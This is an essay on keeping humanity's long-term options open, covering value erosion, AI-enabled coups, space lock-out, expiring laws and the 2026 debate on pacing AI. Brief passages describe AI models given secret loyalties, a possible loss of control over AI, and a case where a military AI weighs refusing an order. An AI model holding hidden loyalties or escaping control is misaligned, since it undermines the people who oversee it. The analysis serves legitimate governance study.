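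Digital minds could go through something similar much faster, because people could copy them and modify them for work. Minds that cared only about their jobs might displace those with other interests. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they could lose conscious experience if being conscious did not help them compete. Even if someone later stopped the competition, it would already have changed the values of whoever then chose the future. In the example, this "value erosion" can lower *q* as well as raise *r*.

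Assadi identifies three things that could prevent it. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong agreements between separate powers could do the same, as when the fishers of Alanya in Turkey shared out their fishing spots by lot and enforced the rules themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their rivals, as some foragers on the Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

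*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong agreements, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, given neither).

Assadi gives no estimates, but illustrative probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% multiply to 21%. Dismissing the danger would require being very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

Modern history seems to be evidence against this, because many countries keep policies that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which they often restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, even though fossil fuels are generally more dangerous. He replies that technology now changes too quickly for competition to weed out such policies, and that growth leaves people with plenty to spare. The rapid change and the growth may not last. But if erosion sets in only after growth and invention slow down, it is a much greater threat to a delay of centuries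 than to one of a few years, unless digital minds speed it up.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values would lose even if AIs reliably served the people who owned them. He is fairly hopeful about contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races, because all sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to make a deal. He worries more that good values may be at a disadvantage when they compete with other values.

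The opposing view is that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and differ only in how they use what they gain. Carlsmith calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and thinks it may well be false. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy them, and couldn't bargain with them to stop the waste, because they value the consumption itself.

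People with good values may face more ordinary handicaps, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile human bodies. Carlsmith also suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards. If so, the advice to wait and think could harm those who follow it unless their rivals follow it too.

It is unclear how bad such a world would be. Locust-like agents would need to be highly intelligent and able to build spaceships, and any mind that sophisticated might be conscious. If defence is much easier than attack in space, they also couldn't take galaxies that others already held. Carlsmith still thinks nobody should simply let unlimited competition run, because the result could plausibly be very bad.

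### Why some commitments may have to come early

If competition could decide the future before deliberation ends, people who want time to think have to limit competition before they know what future they want. Carlsmith's examples include a ban on creating agents with locust-like values and restrictions on settling space or building up military power. These limits have to come early, because agents that had already grown powerful could resist them. A ban on creating locust-like agents would close off some futures, but far fewer than a final division of the stars would.

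Bargaining may also be easier early on. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people today could get most of what they want from a modest share of resources, because extra goods soon add little to their lives. Once these people are very rich, their remaining desires may be for things they always want more of, such as galaxies, so a settlement that would satisfy nearly everyone now might satisfy few of them later.

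Early limits are also dangerous. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government raises the risk of global tyranny, and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Carlsmith warns that people who support more central control tend to picture the ideal version and may get a much worse one.

In the invented example, waiting and choosing now can have similar values. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and unlimited competition would cause the bad outcome half the time. Waiting is then worth 46, less than the 55 from choosing now. A world authority that cut this risk to 10%, but had a 30% chance of becoming a tyranny, would reduce *r* to 37%. Waiting would then be worth 55.4, hardly better than choosing now. Assadi suggests that agreements between separate powers may be more promising than a world government. If they limited competition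 equally well with only a 10% chance of tyranny, *r* would be 19% and waiting would be worth about 68.

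## Four ways to delay, and what stands against each

If a small group used AI to seize power, it alone could settle every other open question, including who gets the stars and how long anyone can keep deliberating. MacAskill puts preventing this first in his list of delaying measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

### Preventing autocracy after AGI

A coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI could replace both. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. A developer might give them secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group might have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

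Governments can guard against AI that is loyal to one leader by requiring it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Developers can test models for hidden loyalties and secure them so that even senior executives have limited access. To stop one group from keeping the best AI to itself, armies can buy from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government can oversee how armies use it.

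It is hard to specify when an AI should refuse. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, which Forethought published in October 2026, Davidson imagines a general who commands drones, robots and armoured vehicles through an AI. The general orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, and produces an authentic Justice Department memorandum that calls the deployment lawful. The AI finds the legal reasoning unsound, but doesn't know that the head of the office that issued the memorandum is the general's associate. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would put the AI's own reading of the law above that of a legitimate legal authority. Even a lawful order can be dangerous, such as one to bring the whole automated military under a single terminal that a thief or usurper could later use. Davidson offers no solutions to these cases.

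In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, another October 2026 article, Stefan Torges looks to nuclear command for safeguards, because there too a few people control overwhelming force. Torges recommends authenticating orders cryptographically and limiting how much of the force any one part of the network can reach. Commanders have good reason to adopt both safeguards, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned AI. Torges also suggests requiring more than one person to commit the force, or letting AIs refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Commanders often resist these checks, which usually can't be installed without their agreement. The measure's main weakness is that the people best placed to stage a coup can also block the safeguards against it.

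MacAskill also wants to prevent any single country from dominating the world. He argues that even a democracy could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour.

By late 2026, outside scrutiny of AI companies had begun, but it was voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has started working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. A White House accord in September 2026 encouraged similar steps across the industry. Such evaluators mainly check safety, but they might also notice an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty.

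### Postponing claims in space

Delaying large-scale settlement would leave open who owns the resources beyond Earth. MacAskill wants to restrict claims inside the solar system as well as outside it, because the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of that energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

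The restrictions could be outright bans on owning or using certain resources, or rules requiring the approval of many countries before anyone makes a claim. They could also be non-binding agreements such as the Artemis Accords, or "if-then" agreements that take effect only if a specified event happens. MacAskill suggests two possible triggers: the start of an intelligence explosion, or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

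If-then agreements require little of countries that expect the trigger to be decades away. But a badly chosen trigger could be met without the event it is meant to detect. If the trigger were the space industry reaching 1% of the world economy, for example, more satellite internet could set it off without anyone claiming an asteroid. The industry already makes up about 0.6%, according to a figure that Forethought cites, mostly because of services such as communications and navigation. If the trigger were an intelligence explosion, somebody would have to decide when it had begun, quite possibly against the objections of the country where it was happening.

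MacAskill thinks governments and companies don't take such proposals seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Their doubt may make small changes easier, because few people would oppose them. For example, a new space law could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

Whoever reaches space first might keep everyone else out. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse examine this possibility in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, which Forethought published in October 2026. They call it "lock-out", a term MacAskill had used for a ban on settlement that applies to everyone. In "soft" lock-out, the leader occupies the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that this would add only $49–73 billion (5–7%) to the cost of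 a rival presence in space worth about $1 trillion.

"Hard" lock-out means shooting down rivals' rockets as they launch, using interceptors in orbit. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system designed to cover today's launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already planning a similar system for missile defence, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea of such interceptors back to a 1961 Air Force programme. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets in quick succession, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth.

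Stone and colleagues give about a 5% chance that lock-out leads to one power dominating all others, and about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large lead that others could still overcome. In the remaining 10%, the balance of power in space reflects the one on Earth. So an early lead in orbit would probably not settle who controls the future. But a 5% chance of permanent domination is high for a programme that a government could begin in the name of missile defence.

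The same technology makes a ban on settlement harder to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* explains that distance and travel time make central enforcement far harder once settlers have spread out, so a ban would have to stop them near Earth. Interceptors built to stop them could also protect a monopoly. A ban run by one country might therefore let that country decide who eventually settles space, unless other powers shared control of enforcement.

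MacAskill's 2025 account showed little sign of such restrictions, describing the United States as very permissive towards private extraction of space resources. It was also unclear which private uses of space would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the subject.

### Laws and institutions that expire

An expiry date postpones the choice of permanent rules. MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew it. He thinks this is especially sensible where nobody yet has the wisdom to choose well, as with AI rights, the use of space and possibly governing a project to build AGI.

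Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789, arguing that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He based the number on mortality tables, which indicated that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. AI could undermine this reasoning, because a generation might never end if people stopped dying, and a new majority could appear within days if digital minds could copy themselves.

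Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more practical precedent. Its members founded it under interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

However, the members of Intelsat still had bargaining power when the interim terms ran out. A temporary agreement on AI might expire after one country had built superintelligence, and that country could then dictate the new terms or let the old ones lapse. Madison similarly worried, in his reply to Jefferson, that a government that ended on a fixed date risked leaving nobody in charge. A fixed date is also a poor way to decide when an agreement should expire if decades of progress can happen in a year. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire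 after computers had done a certain amount of work, but then whoever owned the most data centres could bring the date forward.

Some rules must not lapse if we are to keep choices open. To keep revising its laws, a society needs elections, free debate and a ban on coups, and these must be harder to change than ordinary laws. In 2026 MacAskill compared this problem with the one the US Constitutional Convention faced.

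That convention set a procedure for debate and amendment, but it also stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any earlier amendment of that clause. The delegates did this to win the support of southern states. The clause expired on schedule, but it had protected a great wrong for twenty years. People drafting a constitution for the age of AI would also be tempted to win agreement by protecting some group's interests from amendment, and an AGI that enforced the text could make that protection last far longer. Such constitutions are still proposals, including MacAskill's suggestion of a world constitution that would last only a year.

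### Slowing the intelligence explosion

Slowing the intelligence explosion would postpone many decisions at once, because the technologies that could make a choice permanent would all arrive later. It is also the hardest delay to arrange. The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can gain by racing ahead if the other holds back, so both may race even though both would prefer that neither did. Laws against faster software progress would also be hard to enforce, and better software alone might be enough for an explosion.

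MacAskill replies that the two countries would face this choice repeatedly. If one suddenly sped up, the other would soon learn of it through its spies and could speed up too. He also thinks both governments would want to slow down, since people at the top of the existing order have little reason to risk a new one.

This works only under certain conditions. Suppose that each month a country gains *T* if it races while its rival holds back, *R* if both hold back, and *P* if both race. If it cheats, its rival finds out after *k* months and both then race forever. Holding back is the better choice if

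δ*ᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where δ is how much next month matters compared with this one, including the chance that neither country has won by then. If *T*, *R* and *P* are 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. With δ at 0.9, a country has no reason to cheat as long as its rival would find out within six months. With δ at 0.7, the limit is one month. An intelligence explosion could lower δ sharply, because a short lead might decide the whole contest. Repetition therefore helps most before the explosion becomes very fast.

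A country with a secure lead would have less to fear from slowing down. The United States could extend its lead through investment, export controls on chips, protection against theft and the recruitment of Chinese researchers, then use some of that lead to slow down at the crucial time. It could do so by keeping humans involved in AI research and by not pooling all its companies' chips, since pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Countries could also work together on a single multilateral project. MacAskill admits that one including China currently looks extremely unlikely, but points out that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners after several wars.

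China might also agree to let the United States lead in return for guarantees of its sovereignty and a share of the benefits. MacAskill thinks such a deal would strongly serve American interests, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same either way, so the deal is better only if each extra slice is worth less than the one before, or if the country dislikes risk for some other reason.

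| How value grows with the share | A certain 80% | An 80% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| More slowly (square root of the share) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Faster (square of the share) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Most citizens plausibly have diminishing returns, since a small fraction of such wealth could give them almost everything they want. Leaders who want as many galaxies as possible are less likely to, and leaders who care mainly about dominating their rivals might prefer the gamble. But racing may also reduce the total available to divide. If it carried a 10% chance that AI escaped everyone's control and left nothing for either country, the gamble would be worth only 0.72 even to a leader without diminishing returns.

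LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that countries nearly equal in AI have to take seriously the possibility of losing, so those averse to that risk should be less willing to race. A country that believes it is far ahead has less reason to make a deal on these grounds.

### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories when Stan reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later 1,171. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not to start one immediately. Their reasons were that society "may need the option to buy time" and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends using talks with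 China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Preparing these tools has option value even for people who doubt that a slowdown will be necessary, provided governments don't misuse them.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November sequel outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. One such limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits would come later.

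Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop.

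Häggström supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is enough for a treaty conference but not for the decades of reflection that Torges thinks people may need. The actual delays could be shorter, because older models can keep working on AI research during each wait.

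David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Sacks argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a serious objection to audits and risk assessments that apply to every developer. It is a weaker objection to a waiting period for the most advanced models, which would mostly slow the leaders and give followers time to catch up.

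Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that companies should police themselves, especially one that is winning the race. A binding law would meet this objection better than Anthropic's voluntary wait, but only if someone other than the companies wrote it. According to VandeHei and Allen, there was still no such law by early December.

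In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and considers whether it would harm national security. He estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The lab could therefore give up much of its research computing and still match its rival's speed, and the country could use the freed computing power for safety, security and running more AI workers.

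The estimate suggests that the United States could slow down modestly without losing its lead, but it assumes the country keeps its advantage in chips. Parrack also calls the research lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy American models overnight. That weakens the case for racing to extend the lead, because the United States may not be able to keep what it gains. American labs therefore also need much better security, and Parrack thinks a slower pace would give them time to build it.

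### A pause that never ends

A successful pause could itself close off future options. Stopping frontier AI everywhere would require somebody to inspect data centres and block forbidden training for as long as the pause lasted. The officials who did this would gain power from it, and could always cite some remaining danger as a reason to continue. MacAskill thinks a slowdown is feasible because leaders dislike gambling on a new world order. If so, they may also dislike ending a pause that protects the old one. A society without new technology would also be easier to keep stable, as Finnveden and colleagues argued.

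If a pause became permanent, humanity would lose the medical benefits of advanced AI and perhaps any chance of settling the stars. If value grows in proportion to resources, never settling the stars would lose nearly all of the future's potential value. In the rule for when waiting is worthwhile, the chance of a permanent pause therefore counts as part of *r*, the risk that a bad outcome arrives before anyone chooses.

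This is a much stronger objection to an indefinite worldwide ban than to a 90-day wait. A pause could also end automatically unless several independent powers agreed to extend it, so that no single government could keep it going. But a known end date would encourage companies to stockpile chips and ideas, so progress might be even faster when the pause ended.

### When the measures conflict

Some of MacAskill's proposals for preventing autocracy would speed up AI. He suggests that democracies could remove unnecessary regulatory barriers so that autocracies don't overtake them, whereas slowing AI down would mean more safety testing and perhaps paying AIs for their labour. Expiry dates can also conflict with preventing autocracy, since a ban on AI-enabled coups is one of the last rules anyone should allow to lapse.

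The sharpest conflict is over a single leading project. The people controlling a project without close rivals could stop and start it as they pleased, but they might also gain control of the world. MacAskill prefers versions that divide the power, such as a lead shared by a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or one leading country with several AI companies and strong protections against takeover. Each gives up some of the speed and secrecy that would make a single project effective. Agreeing to stop may also be harder with more parties involved.

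MacAskill has also noted that a single decision-maker can be more likely to reach a near-best future than several independent ones, if that decision-maker's choices are correlated. Suppose that such a future requires five choices to go right, each with a 10% chance. If five independent groups make one choice each, the chance that all five are right is 1 in 100,000. If one ruler makes all five and is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chance is 10%.

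The result reverses if one good group is enough. When five groups share the stars and trade, a group with the right values might secure most of what matters without the others' agreement. The chance that at least one of the five is right is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single ruler. People who seize absolute power may also be much less likely than average to choose well. So the case for one decision-maker depends on whether one group's mistake would ruin what the others do, and on who would end up in charge.
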